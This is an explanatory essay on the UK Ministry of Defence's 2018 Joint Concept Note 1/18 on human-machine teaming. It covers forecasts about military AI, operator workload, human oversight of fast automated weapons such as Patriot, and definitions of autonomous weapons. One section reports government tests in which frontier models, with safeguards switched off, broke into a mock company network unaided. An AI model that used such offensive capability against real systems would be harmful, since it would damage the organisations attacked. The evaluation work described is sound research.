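# Human-Machine Teaming: The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Concept Note 1/18

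## What the note is, what it predicted and what it recommended

Joint Concept Note 1/18, *Human-Machine Teaming*, which the UK Ministry of Defence released on 18 May 2018, covers how the British armed forces should combine people with artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Its central claim is that advantage in war will go to the side with the best teams of humans and machines, not necessarily the side with the best machines. On its web page for the note, the Ministry recommended it to anyone who wants to understand how AI, robotics and data can change conflict.

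The writers worked at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), a think tank inside the Ministry, at Shrivenham near Swindon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre* (2016), a pamphlet about the unit, describes it as independent and gives its mission as producing work that informs strategy, new capabilities and operations. The unit became Defence Futures in 2024 and, after a further reform, Defence Futures and Force Design, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page.

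A joint concept note explores how the forces might fight over roughly the next twenty years, beyond the period covered by current budgets and policy, to give the people who write policy and buy equipment a basis for their arguments. It neither tells forces how to operate today, as doctrine does, nor commits the government, as policy does, so nothing in JCN 1/18 binds anyone. The note still has some official standing. The Chiefs of Staff directed its release, and the foreword ends with the titles of two senior posts, the Ministry's Chief Scientific Adviser and the Director of DCDC, but no names. Major General Mitch Mitchell was Director in 2018, according to the UK Ministry of Defence news story *Research partnership visits Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC)*.

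JCN 1/18 sits below JCN 1/17, *Future Force Concept*, and expands on its findings. In JCN 1/17, the Chiefs of Staff agreed nine challenges for the future force. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of Command and Control* (JCN 2/17, 2017) took up one of them, how to make command more agile. DCDC kept JCN 1/18 consistent with JCN 2/17, which the Ministry has since withdrawn. Both papers look ahead to 2035. The four chapters of JCN 1/18 cover the economic and technical background, the evolution of the machines, the effects on conflict, and teaming itself. A list of deductions follows, then a lexicon and an annex on the meaning of "autonomy", a word central to the argument over autonomous weapons.

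The forecast relies on three terms. *Narrow AI* is AI for specific tasks, such as recognising faces, unlike artificial general intelligence, which could do whatever a human mind can. *Remote and automated systems* (RAS) is the paper's term for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines, together with the software that runs them. Other documents use RAS to mean "robotic and autonomous systems". The *OODA loop* is the American colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making in conflict, and its steps are observe, orient, decide and act. For example, a pilot sees something, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the loop again. If one side completes the loop faster, its opponent ends up responding to a situation that has already changed.

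### The forecast

Joint Concept Note 1/18 based its forecast on the resources AI needs, which it listed as computing hardware, algorithms and data, along with the skilled people and money that produce them. Armed forces were at a disadvantage in nearly all of these. Companies in Silicon Valley and China were outspending the entire US government's research budget for mathematics, robotics and computer science. Technology firms were buying start-ups just to get their staff, at an average of $5–10 million per expert. Much of the Ministry of Defence's own data was fragmented or behind interfaces that its suppliers controlled. The note called the shortage of skilled people the major strategic issue for every country and company. It expected the best systems to stay in civilian hands and their owners to become less and less willing to share them.

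The Ministry predicted two opposing effects. Whoever could afford the best AI would pull ahead of everyone else, in the extreme case permanently. But phones, quadcopters and self-driving cars would make navigation, image recognition and precision cheap, so minor powers and armed groups could do things that only rich states could do before. The Ministry thought national income would become a poor guide to military strength, and gave as examples Russia, for its mathematicians, and Singapore, for its electronics industry. The paper does not estimate which effect will be stronger, though a planner would want to know.

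AI makes robots less dependent on radio links. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a link, which an enemy can jam or other traffic can crowd out. An aircraft that does more for itself needs less of a link and keeps working without one. Human-Machine Teaming gives the example of an order to go to a place, watch it, report enemy units and otherwise send only a health check every three days.

From there they expected machines to enter service in three overlapping phases:

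- **Augment.** Machines add modestly to existing forces. Most are remote-controlled vehicles, or software for single jobs, and commanders amend their structures without rebuilding them.
- **Parallel.** Machines work beside crewed equipment as its equals. Long-endurance surveillance, automated supply and loitering munitions (weapons that circle until a target appears) all arrive, and they collect so much data that only other machines can sort it.
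- **Supersede.** Some existing equipment, though by no means all, becomes obsolete. Large, expensive platforms that are few in number and need a lot of supply are most at risk.

A machine could supersede an existing system directly. An uncrewed fighter might react faster than any human pilot, and Joint Concept Note 1/18 cites a program that had already beaten US pilots in simulators while running on a $35 computer. A machine could also supersede a system without attacking it. If swarms of cheap munitions destroyed the fuel tankers, heavy armour would be stranded.

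Joint Concept Note 1/18 gives no dates for its phases, on the grounds that progress would probably be exponential, which ruled out a confident timetable. That assumption also makes the forecast hard to disprove, since a disappointing year can always count as the flat part of the curve. The note does name one constraint. How much AI the forces can use depends on assurance, the testing and evidence that justify confidence in how a system will behave. Defence equipment normally responds to the same conditions in the same way, and its makers certify it on that basis, but many AI techniques are unpredictable and opaque.

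The third chapter applies the forecast to each stage of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Sensors and pattern-recognising software come to dominate observation, though an opponent can fool them. The note reproduces a picture of a panda that a program labels a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after pixel changes invisible to humans. Orienting becomes a problem of handling the volume of data, and decisions speed up most in simple areas that contain only combatants. The note makes its boldest claims about action. Small, dispersed networks with good AI might defeat large forces with older AI, because an army that masses exposes itself to attrition while its dispersed enemy offers only fleeting targets. That should help the tactical defender. It also helps whichever side deploys first, because that side can place sensors undisturbed and learn what normal activity looks like before the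 other moves. If so, both sides in a crisis would have a reason to move early, but the note does not explore this danger.

### Battleships, aircraft and a $200 drone

Human-Machine Teaming supports its three phases with an example from the years between the world wars. Battleships had been the decisive weapon at sea in the First World War, so they received most of the naval money afterwards. Their displacement almost tripled, the range of their main guns doubled and their speed rose by half. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, short-ranged and lightly armed, useful mainly for scouting and for directing the guns. Competing manufacturers improved them quickly, largely for civilian customers, and by 1941 carrier aviation dominated naval warfare. Aircraft had first augmented the battleship, then operated in parallel with it, then superseded it. The note concludes that spending brings small gains in a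 mature technology and large ones in a young technology, and that many cheap systems can overwhelm a few expensive ones.

The history supports the point about young technologies better than the point about cheapness. A naval aircraft cost little compared with a battleship, but it needed an aircraft carrier to reach the battle, and carriers were few, large and expensive. We also already know that naval aircraft succeeded. In the same years the US Navy paid for giant airships, another young technology, and got very little for its money. A planner can't use the analogy to tell in advance whether a new technology will turn out like the aircraft or the airship.

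The paper's other main example is about price. In March 2017 General David Perkins of the US Army revealed that an American ally had used a $3 million Patriot missile against a quadcopter that cost $200 on Amazon, a ratio of 15,000 to one. Soon afterwards it emerged that Houthi rebels in Yemen had used low-cost drones to disable Patriot systems in Saudi Arabia. Human-Machine Teaming concluded that cheap, simple machines were already eroding an economic advantage NATO had enjoyed since the 1980s. It called for defences that do not cost far more than the threats they stop, and suggested that lasers, which cost little per shot, might eventually qualify if engineers could solve the problems of power and heat.

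The ratio slightly overstates the defender's disadvantage, because the missile protects whatever the drone was about to hit, and $3 million may be a fair price for saving a radar or a fuel depot. The disadvantage becomes serious when the drones keep coming, because the defender runs out of missiles long before the attacker runs out of quadcopters.

### The recommendations

The paper presents its recommendations as seven "deductions and insights", each with its own heading. Most read as statements about the future, and none sets a budget or a deadline.

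Two of the headings cover getting and keeping the technology. Under "The potential of artificial intelligence and protecting access", the UK Ministry of Defence warned that states, companies and even individuals could gain a temporary lead by buying or stealing the best AI, and that protecting it, including in private firms, might become a matter of national security. Under "Accessing skills and the race for technological advantage", the ministry called for early investment in education. It also wanted the military to keep leading investment in fields where companies will not, such as stealth, and to form partnerships with industry that exploit commercial technology faster than an opponent can.

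Three more describe the fighting itself. "Robotic and artificial intelligence systems are likely to revolutionise the battlespace" covers smaller headquarters, faster decisions and contests of deception at machine speed. "Creating mass effect" covers networks of cheap systems that can take losses no crewed force could accept. "The new economics of warfare" calls for the right mix of a few highly capable systems and many cheap ones. It also calls for planners to judge quality across the whole force instead of comparing one ship or aircraft with another, as they had been used to doing.

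"Optimising human-machine teaming" and "Trust and assurance for artificial intelligence" are about people. Here the note recommends that the forces learn what humans and machines each do best, train them together, build testing and certification regimes and keep a human accountable. Variable autonomy, which means adjusting how much a machine does by itself as the risk changes, belongs with these two.

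The chapters contain firmer proposals. Since the Ministry would struggle to compete with technology firms for recruits, it could at least keep a register of security-cleared British nationals with skills in AI and robotics. It also needed enough knowledgeable staff to buy AI intelligently. To secure its supply, Britain could either build a sufficient industrial and research base at home or become able to assure components against clear standards for AI, robotics and cyber security. The note acknowledged a problem with the second option, which was that guarantees about the behaviour of embedded AI would be very difficult to obtain. It also identified an opening for Britain in low-power AI chips, where British research was good, and suggested that these might prove as valuable as high-grade steel had been to the Victorians.

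Joint Concept Note 1/18 called for faster procurement, because cheap machines for particular tasks need short service lives and quick replacement. Control systems had to be open enough for many different operators to borrow the same drone. The note also recommended constant experiment in laboratories, wargames and live exercises against thinking opponents, with both the equipment and the organisation changing as results came in. Headquarters staff were also to practise working without the new systems, in case they failed.

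### Two forecasts against the evidence of 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence expected AI to change cyber operations first, because everything in cyberspace is already code, and radio bandwidth and electric power hardly constrain it. The most challenging attackers are "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups that watch a network continuously and wait for its defender to make a mistake. The Ministry predicted that software would take over this search for weaknesses, so that anyone able to buy or steal the program could attack like an expert, and judged this "likely to be a live issue by 2020 or soon thereafter".

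The prediction was about six years early if the test is whether an AI can break into a whole network unaided. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much harder test. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol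 failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Attacks on real organisations show the same trend, though less dramatically. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at a record rate in September 2026, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial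 ones, and they exploited only old weaknesses.

The Ministry was right about the economics but wrong about the date and the route. *Human-Machine Teaming* predicted that the danger would come from programs that learn tactics by playing computer games, and mentioned DeepMind's work on StarCraft II. AISI regards hacking skill as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The note also predicted a thriving black market in stolen AI. The illegal resellers are something like one, but theft has become less necessary because developers give capable models away. In mid-2026 AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.

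It is harder to tell whether AI attacks "demand" AI defences, as the Ministry held. The NCSC said in November that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But Zero Energy followed many of those practices, and GPT-6.2 Astra still got through every time.

Later events test the forecast of cheap drones in large numbers less independently, because Joint Concept Note 1/18 based it partly on the small drones already in use in Ukraine, Syria and Iraq. Drone use reached a much larger scale after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both armies used small, inexpensive drones in enormous numbers to scout, direct artillery and strike vehicles and soldiers, much as the note's economic argument would suggest. Neither gave up artillery, armour or crewed aircraft, so the war looks more like the note's "parallel" phase than its "supersede" phase. The large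 numbers also came mainly from cheap manufacture, whereas the Ministry had expected AI to let the number of machines grow independently of the number of people. In the first years of the war, a human pilot steered most of the small attack drones, usually one at a time.

### The limit to narrow AI

The UK Ministry of Defence limited the paper to the era of narrow AI, which it expected to continue for some time. It stated that the paper's assumptions and deductions will no longer be valid when, or if, general AI approaches. The paper's time horizon is therefore 2035 or the approach of general AI, whichever comes sooner.

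Whether the clause has already taken effect depends on which of the paper's two descriptions of general AI one uses. The main text describes a machine that can do everything a human brain can, equally well, while a footnote describes one that can apply its intelligence to any kind of problem without modification. The models of late 2026 fit the footnote's description much better. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a single model for software engineering, complex legal work and long tasks whose requirements change along the way. This is the company's description of its own product, but when the same model broke into Zero Energy, AISI watched it form hypotheses, run experiments and build its own tools.

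None of this shows a machine that matches people at everything or involves moving around a physical battlefield. But the Ministry's word was "approaches", which requires less than matching people. A reader in 2026 has good reason to distrust the paper wherever it relies on machines being poor at unfamiliar problems. Its claims about prices, suppliers and slow procurement do not depend on AI staying narrow.

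## Why the note wants people and machines in teams

Joint Concept Note 1/18 makes the case for teaming in its third and fourth chapters, starting with which jobs machines can do. The UK Ministry of Defence proposed judging how hard a task is to automate by how readily someone can write it down as rules, measures and recognisable features. People tend to judge this by how much mental effort the task takes them. By the Ministry's test, accounting, insurance estimates and medical diagnosis are fairly easy for machines, while waiting at table and caring for the elderly are hard.

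Machines are good at sorting structured data, counting, classifying and repeating a movement, and they don't get tired, but they handle ambiguity badly. People judge context better, and when they meet something new they borrow an approach from a task they already know, so even a poor response is usually of some use. The Ministry's example is an infantry assault in a city, where a soldier has to judge whether the figure ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun, and also has to open doors, climb ropes and shift debris. Jobs like this would be the last to be automated. Parts of the comparison are now out of date, which the paper allowed for by limiting it to narrow AI. Human-Machine Teaming lists images among the things that machines understand poorly, though it acknowledges in the same paragraph that machines had begun to beat people at recognising images.

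The argument for teams depends mostly on how people and machines each fail. An automated system works well in the conditions its designers expected. Outside them, it either fails or detects that it is near its limit and alerts a human operator. The alert comes at a moment of high stress, to someone who has had little to do for hours. People struggle to stay attentive while monitoring, and their skills fade without practice. The Ministry's textbook case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled an aircraft they could still have flown.

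The Ministry rejected the approach it called "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder". The remainder is mostly rare, difficult cases, and the people who handle them have had the least practice. Such a system is cheap to build and breaks easily. The Ministry wanted designers to give people work that keeps them alert, such as searching for a known object or exploring for anything odd. It also wanted the system to track how busy its operators were and take over some of their work when they had too much.

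### Control that can tighten and loosen

Under mission command, which armies already use, a commander says what to achieve and lets the subordinate decide how, within limits that depend on the risk. The Ministry extended this to machines through variable autonomy. An operator might let a drone fly its own search pattern over empty sea, then take closer control when it reaches a fishing fleet. A person still judges the risk, because it depends on context. How much control a person has over a machine can also depend on their role. A watchkeeper in an operations room should not be able to fly a complex aircraft, but could, with permission, briefly turn its camera to show the pilot a target.

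In a fast tactical fight, machines will act faster than people can follow. The Ministry still wanted human oversight, partly to catch machines whose interactions produce results their managers never intended. It gave the example of the stock market "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out trillions of dollars of value in under 36 minutes. People also had to be ready to step in when events went beyond what a machine could handle.

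Neither is possible if the warning comes too late, so alerts must leave the operator time to understand the situation, decide and act. This is hard because speed is the main reason for using the machine. The paper concedes that people can't monitor or restrain the fastest systems without help from other machines, which can also fail.

A person can also be present, alert and in time to act without really making the decision. If an AI filters the information so that only one choice looks rational, the result is what the Ministry called the "illusion of a human made decision". Suppose a targeting program shows an officer a vehicle marked as a 94% match but leaves out two reports that the vehicle belongs to a hospital. The officer approves the strike, and the record shows that a human chose it. More vigilance would not help. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, argues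 more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service.

### Patriot in 2003

The Ministry's main evidence from combat is the US Army's Patriot air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, traced the automatic mode's problems to its design, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after firing at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

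During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot shot down a British Tornado, which it had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that targets could be checked again before any launch, but they left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor detected a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile and destroyed it.

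Hawley was not surprised. He had warned of this kind of accident in a 1992 paper, and the Army had since cut both the experience and the training of its crews. He thinks a more automatic system needs operators with more skill, because an operator who must step in has to understand what the automation is doing as well as the battle.

This evidence supports the Ministry's view that machines are brittle and the people monitoring them are unprepared, but it supports the Ministry's proposed solution less well. Commanders introduced the standby arrangement to put a human back in charge, but it contributed to the loss of the F-18 because the officer did not know, or did not remember, which mode the batteries were in. Variable autonomy would give crews many more settings to keep track of than Patriot's two. However, Hawley's chief complaint about the automatic mode was that operators could influence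 it at only a few points, and finer control would help with that.

Hawley is also more pessimistic than the Ministry about people. He said it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that current systems occupy a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that works without help. The Ministry's teams would operate there. He still favours high automation for some jobs, such as defending against dozens of ballistic missiles arriving together, when operators who insist on approving every shot will be overwhelmed.

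### How many machines one person can run

The Ministry cited estimates of how many machines one person can control that ranged from about four to more than 80. The low figure comes from trials that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research arm, ran with the company Qinetiq in 2016. Operators could cope with four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. They could keep watching video from four circling drones, but flying one drone through difficult terrain under threat needed their full attention, and they ignored the other machines, deliberately or not.

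A simple model shows why. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, treat the operator as someone serving a queue. Each robot needs attention for an interaction time, *IT*, after which it performs acceptably for a neglect time, *NT*. One person can therefore keep this many robots going:

*N* = 1 + *NT* / *IT*

If *IT* is 15 seconds and *NT* is 60 seconds (both invented values), the operator can run five drones, about the limit in the British trials. Suppose one of the five then has to fly through a defended valley and needs two minutes of continuous control. The first of the other four needs attention after 15 seconds, and all four need it by the end of the first minute. By the time the operator is free, the first has been waiting for 105 seconds.

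With variable autonomy, the operator can first put the other four drones into simple orbits that they can hold for five minutes, so that none of them needs attention until the fifth is out of the valley. The operator still needs an alert if something unexpected happens, and it has to come early enough to act on. If the operator needs 30 seconds to hand over the fifth drone and understand the new problem, a ten-second warning is too short.

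The number of drones one person can run also depends on their reliability. If they need checking every 30 seconds instead of every 60, one person can run only three. Mistrust has a similar effect, because a nervous operator checks the drones even when they are working well. The Ministry cited a 2003 workload analysis by Dixon and Wickens for this. As each operator takes on more machines, a drop in reliability damages trust in the whole system faster, and the loss of trust adds to the workload.

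The Ministry named four sources of trust in a machine:

- **Mechanical understanding:** people are more comfortable with a system when they know how it works.
- **Predictability:** they can anticipate what it will do, including when it receives faulty data.
- **Familiarity:** they have often seen it work.
- **Context:** they adjust their trust to the conditions, as drivers do on icy roads.

These four factors explain why people trust a machine, but not whether they should. Familiarity is the most doubtful of them because, as Hawley warned, long periods of successful operation can make crews complacent, so they skip checks.

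The figure of 80 applies to a swarm that the operator handles as one object. The Ministry attributed it to 2004 work by Lewis and colleagues on search munitions, a cross between a drone and a missile. That work was published in *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams* (Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues, 2006). Drawing a search area on a map is a single action whether eight drones respond or 80, so the effort stays constant. Sycara and Lewis write this as O(1), using computer scientists' notation for how work grows with the size of a problem. Setting each drone's route separately is O(*n*), because twice as many drones take twice the effort. With the invented numbers above, 80 separately managed drones would need 16 operators. Effort grows even faster when the robots depend on one another. If two robots are pushing a box, correcting one means correcting the other, and then the first again.

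So the two figures describe different jobs. But a big swarm is hard to combine with close human judgement, because approving targets is what Sycara and Lewis class as O(*n*) work. One person may be able to send 80 drones to search a valley, but if that person must examine every target before a strike, the targets will wait for attention just as separately controlled drones would.

An experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory shows the difference on a smaller scale. In *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009), 12 men attacked simulated targets with four, eight or 16 munitions. They either directed each munition themselves or chose the targets and let software coordinate the attack. Going from four munitions to 16 raised their average workload score from 29 to 51 under manual control, but only from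 14 to 21 with the software. They hit about as many targets either way. With 16 munitions, planning took 50% longer under manual control than with the software, and the strikes were spread over three times as long, which would give an enemy more time to react.

Field trials have gone beyond 80. In OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. But the operator's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), which cites a 2023 study by Adams and colleagues. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes swarm experiments under the same programme with five human roles, including a commander, an engineer who monitored the health of the robots and the network, and field support staff. An army would therefore need to budget for more than one person per 100 robots.

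### Does a team beat its better half?

The Ministry relies on chess to support its claim that teams outperform either partner alone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. In a passage the Ministry quotes from *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at coaching their computers and concludes that a better process can make up for a weaker player and a weaker computer.

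One tournament is weak evidence, and chess engines in 2005 still made strategic mistakes that a good player could spot. They have since become far stronger than any human. The note itself mentions AlphaZero, which taught itself to play at the highest level in four hours. Whether a person still adds anything to a modern engine is hard to measure, because nearly every game in top-level correspondence chess, where players can consult engines for days over a move, is a draw. Chess therefore no longer shows that the best player is a human with a computer.

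Much more evidence came six years after the note, when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

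The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). One research group had used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for several tasks. People sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong. Some rely too heavily on its suggestions (automation bias), and others ignore good advice.

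This evidence mostly concerns older AI, but a later study found the same pattern with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. The comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but it fits the Ministry's advice to find out what each partner does best. It gives less support to the common arrangement in which the machine recommends a complete decision and a person approves or rejects it. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person in this way.

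The findings also pose a problem for the Ministry because, if teams have an advantage mainly where people outperform AI, the case for teams weakens as AI improves. *Human-Machine Teaming* predicted that people would remain better than machines at judging context for a long time, and its case for teams depends on this.

The Ministry, however, was concerned less with average accuracy than with rare situations that the designers never foresaw, especially ones an enemy had arranged. Sorting bird pictures does not test that. Sycara and Lewis report a closer test, in which 32 people helped a simulated swarm gather information in five environments, from open ground to spaces full of walls and obstacles. A simple algorithm written for the task beat the people in the open, but people who could select and redirect groups of robots did better than the algorithm in the most complex settings. The Ministry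 would have predicted this result, though no one in the experiment was under fire. In the Patriot case, people were at war and did not catch the machine's mistakes.

Defence researchers still use the Ministry's language. In *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of British and American research, Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025) repeat the note's opening claim about "the core of future military advantage" almost word for word. But they judge that machines "fall short of being a team member". People and machines typically work alongside each other, with separate functions in a predictable process. They see this as a stage to get past, but the meta-analyses suggest that a clear division of labour may be the better design.

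### Oversight for the sake of accountability

Some reasons for keeping people involved have nothing to do with accuracy. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, separate the practical reason, that AI is brittle, from the ethical one, that many people think a human should be involved in any use of deadly force. Better engineering might remove the practical reason but not the ethical one. If a force will keep a human in the decision regardless, the meta-analyses are much more favourable to teaming, because people with AI do better on average than people without it.

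The Ministry also wanted "meaningful human accountability", and it noted that human presence matters politically. The Chinese Navy had pulled an American underwater drone out of the sea and kept it for five days, and the Ministry thought China would probably have treated a crewed warship differently.

Keeping a person accountable can reduce accuracy. In the hotel review experiment, human involvement lowered accuracy by four percentage points, and a similar loss in a weapon system could kill more of the wrong people. A government may decide to accept that loss, but the accountability it gains should be real, and the F-18 case suggests that it easily might not be. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The officer had the authority to stop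 the missile, but had not understood that the order would launch one.

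## The dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon

Patriot, even in its automatic mode, was not an autonomous weapon under the definitions in Joint Concept Note 1/18. The note also repeats the Ministry's promise that Britain neither operates nor plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons that promise rules out.

The UK Ministry of Defence took its definitions of automated and autonomous systems from the British supplement to NATO's official terminology. An *automated system* responds to its sensors by following a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An *autonomous system* is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to act to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without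 depending on human oversight, though a person may still oversee it. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

The requirement to understand intent is very hard to meet. A lieutenant ordered to keep reinforcements out of a town can work out that this means holding a bridge, and that the bridge no longer matters once the enemy finds a ford. No weapon foreseen in 2018 could do anything like that. A missile that picked one ship out of a convoy did so by matching radar returns to a stored pattern, without any understanding of the attack's purpose.

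Most participants in the debate set a lower bar. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the usual description of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The test is what the weapon does after someone switches it on, regardless of whether it understands anything.

The British campaign group Article 36 argued in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that the Ministry's definition put autonomous weapons beyond foreseeable technology, perhaps beyond any technology. Britain's promise not to make such weapons could therefore look progressive while leaving the country free to build weapons with more and more autonomy.

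### The definitions applied to three weapons

A landmine fits the description of an automated system because it follows one rule, which is to explode under enough weight. The lexicon's definition is meant for uncrewed vehicles, but the same logic applies to mines. The Ministry's definition treats a system as predictable if its rules are known, yet nobody who knows a mine's rule can predict whom it will hurt. That is a large part of why Britain and most other countries have renounced anti-personnel mines. By the common description of an autonomous weapon, a mine is arguably a very crude example.

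Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects an incoming object, judges whether it is a threat, tracks it and opens fire, because a human crew would often be too slow. That fits the common description of an autonomous weapon, but under the lexicon Phalanx is merely automated. The Ministry evidently saw the difficulty, since it acknowledges in the fuller version of its pledge that Phalanx is "very highly automated". Calling the gun autonomous would not have committed Britain to giving it up. It is one of the easier weapons of this kind to justify, because it protects a single ship, mostly shoots at missiles, and can be turned off by the crew.

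Loitering munitions are harder to classify. A crew might launch one to search a valley for two hours and strike any air defence vehicle it recognises. The crew has chosen the valley, the time limit and the class of target, but the munition selects the particular vehicle, which might be parked beside a school. This is an autonomous weapon by the common description but not by the lexicon, because the munition does not understand the purpose of the attack. If it recognises vehicles with a trained neural network, it may not be an automated system either, because the lexicon defines automated systems as predictable and the Ministry itself considered many AI techniques unpredictable. In that case the munition fits neither of the lexicon's definitions, and the pledge does not cover it.

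The definition also looks odd in light of later progress in AI. In 2018, understanding intent seemed like one of the last abilities machines would acquire. By 2026, AI models could take a general goal, such as breaking into AISI's mock network, and work out how to achieve it. It is debatable whether this counts as understanding, but a drone controlled by such a model would fit the Ministry's definition of "autonomous" better than a munition that attacks whatever matches its template. A pledge that barred the drone but allowed the munition would be strange.

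### What Annex A concedes

In a short annex to the note, the UK Ministry of Defence tried to explain why people who argue about autonomy so often misunderstand each other. Engineers and soldiers tend to use the word in a technical sense, calling a robot autonomous when its abilities exceed the demands of the task, so that nobody has to control it continuously. A machine with long endurance, good reactions and little oversight meets this definition, however simple its programming, and the Ministry accepted that even a landmine can sometimes count as autonomous.

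Lawyers and ethicists often use "autonomous" to describe something that has agency and makes its own decisions, which the Ministry thought arguably applies only to sentient beings. It held that no machine would have this kind of autonomy in the era of narrow AI, because every machine acts only after a human has set it a task. The same paragraph restates the Ministry's pledge not to develop autonomous weapons, which in that context comes close to a promise not to build sentient ones.

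The annex ends by describing autonomy in a relative sense, as a matter of degree that differs from one function to another. A drone might navigate entirely by itself, need some help to identify a target and fire only on command. The Ministry considered this sense often more useful than a "binary autonomous or automated judgement". But the lexicon's definitions and the pledge are both binary. If autonomy comes in degrees, a promise never to build an "autonomous" weapon leaves open how much a machine may do in choosing whom to attack.

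In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, recommended that Britain align its definition with the one used in the rest of the world. It wanted a panel of military and AI experts to agree new wording within eight months. According to Article 36, members of parliament also pressed the defence minister Mark Lancaster several times to change the definition, and the government refused, most recently in a written answer of 23 April. The note came out less than four weeks later with the old definition in its lexicon.

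Article 36 nevertheless welcomed the annex. It called the shift "subtle", neither a rejection of the old definition nor a new one, but thought the relative sense gave officials room to discuss how much human control a weapon needs. It credited the change to pressure from civil society and parliamentarians, above all the Lords committee. The committee's report is a doubtful cause, because it appeared only a month before the note. The Ministry also needed the relative sense for variable autonomy, the adjustable control on which its case for teams relies, so officials may have adopted it for engineering reasons rather than as a concession to campaigners.

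### The case against early rules

The UK Ministry of Defence was wary of passing laws before the technology they regulate arrives, because the laws might prove unworkable or others might misinterpret and misuse them. It cited a Nevada law permitting driverless cars on public roads, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decision-making. Ordinary cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes already met that definition, so the law accidentally placed heavy restrictions on sales, and legislators soon repealed it.

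Nevada made the opposite mistake to the Ministry, whose definition left out weapons that worried nearly everybody else. The state's definition covered cars that nobody had meant to regulate. Nevada then excluded driver aids from the definition and continued to regulate driverless cars. The Ministry could fairly answer that a legislature can amend its own law in one session, whereas an international treaty might take decades to change.

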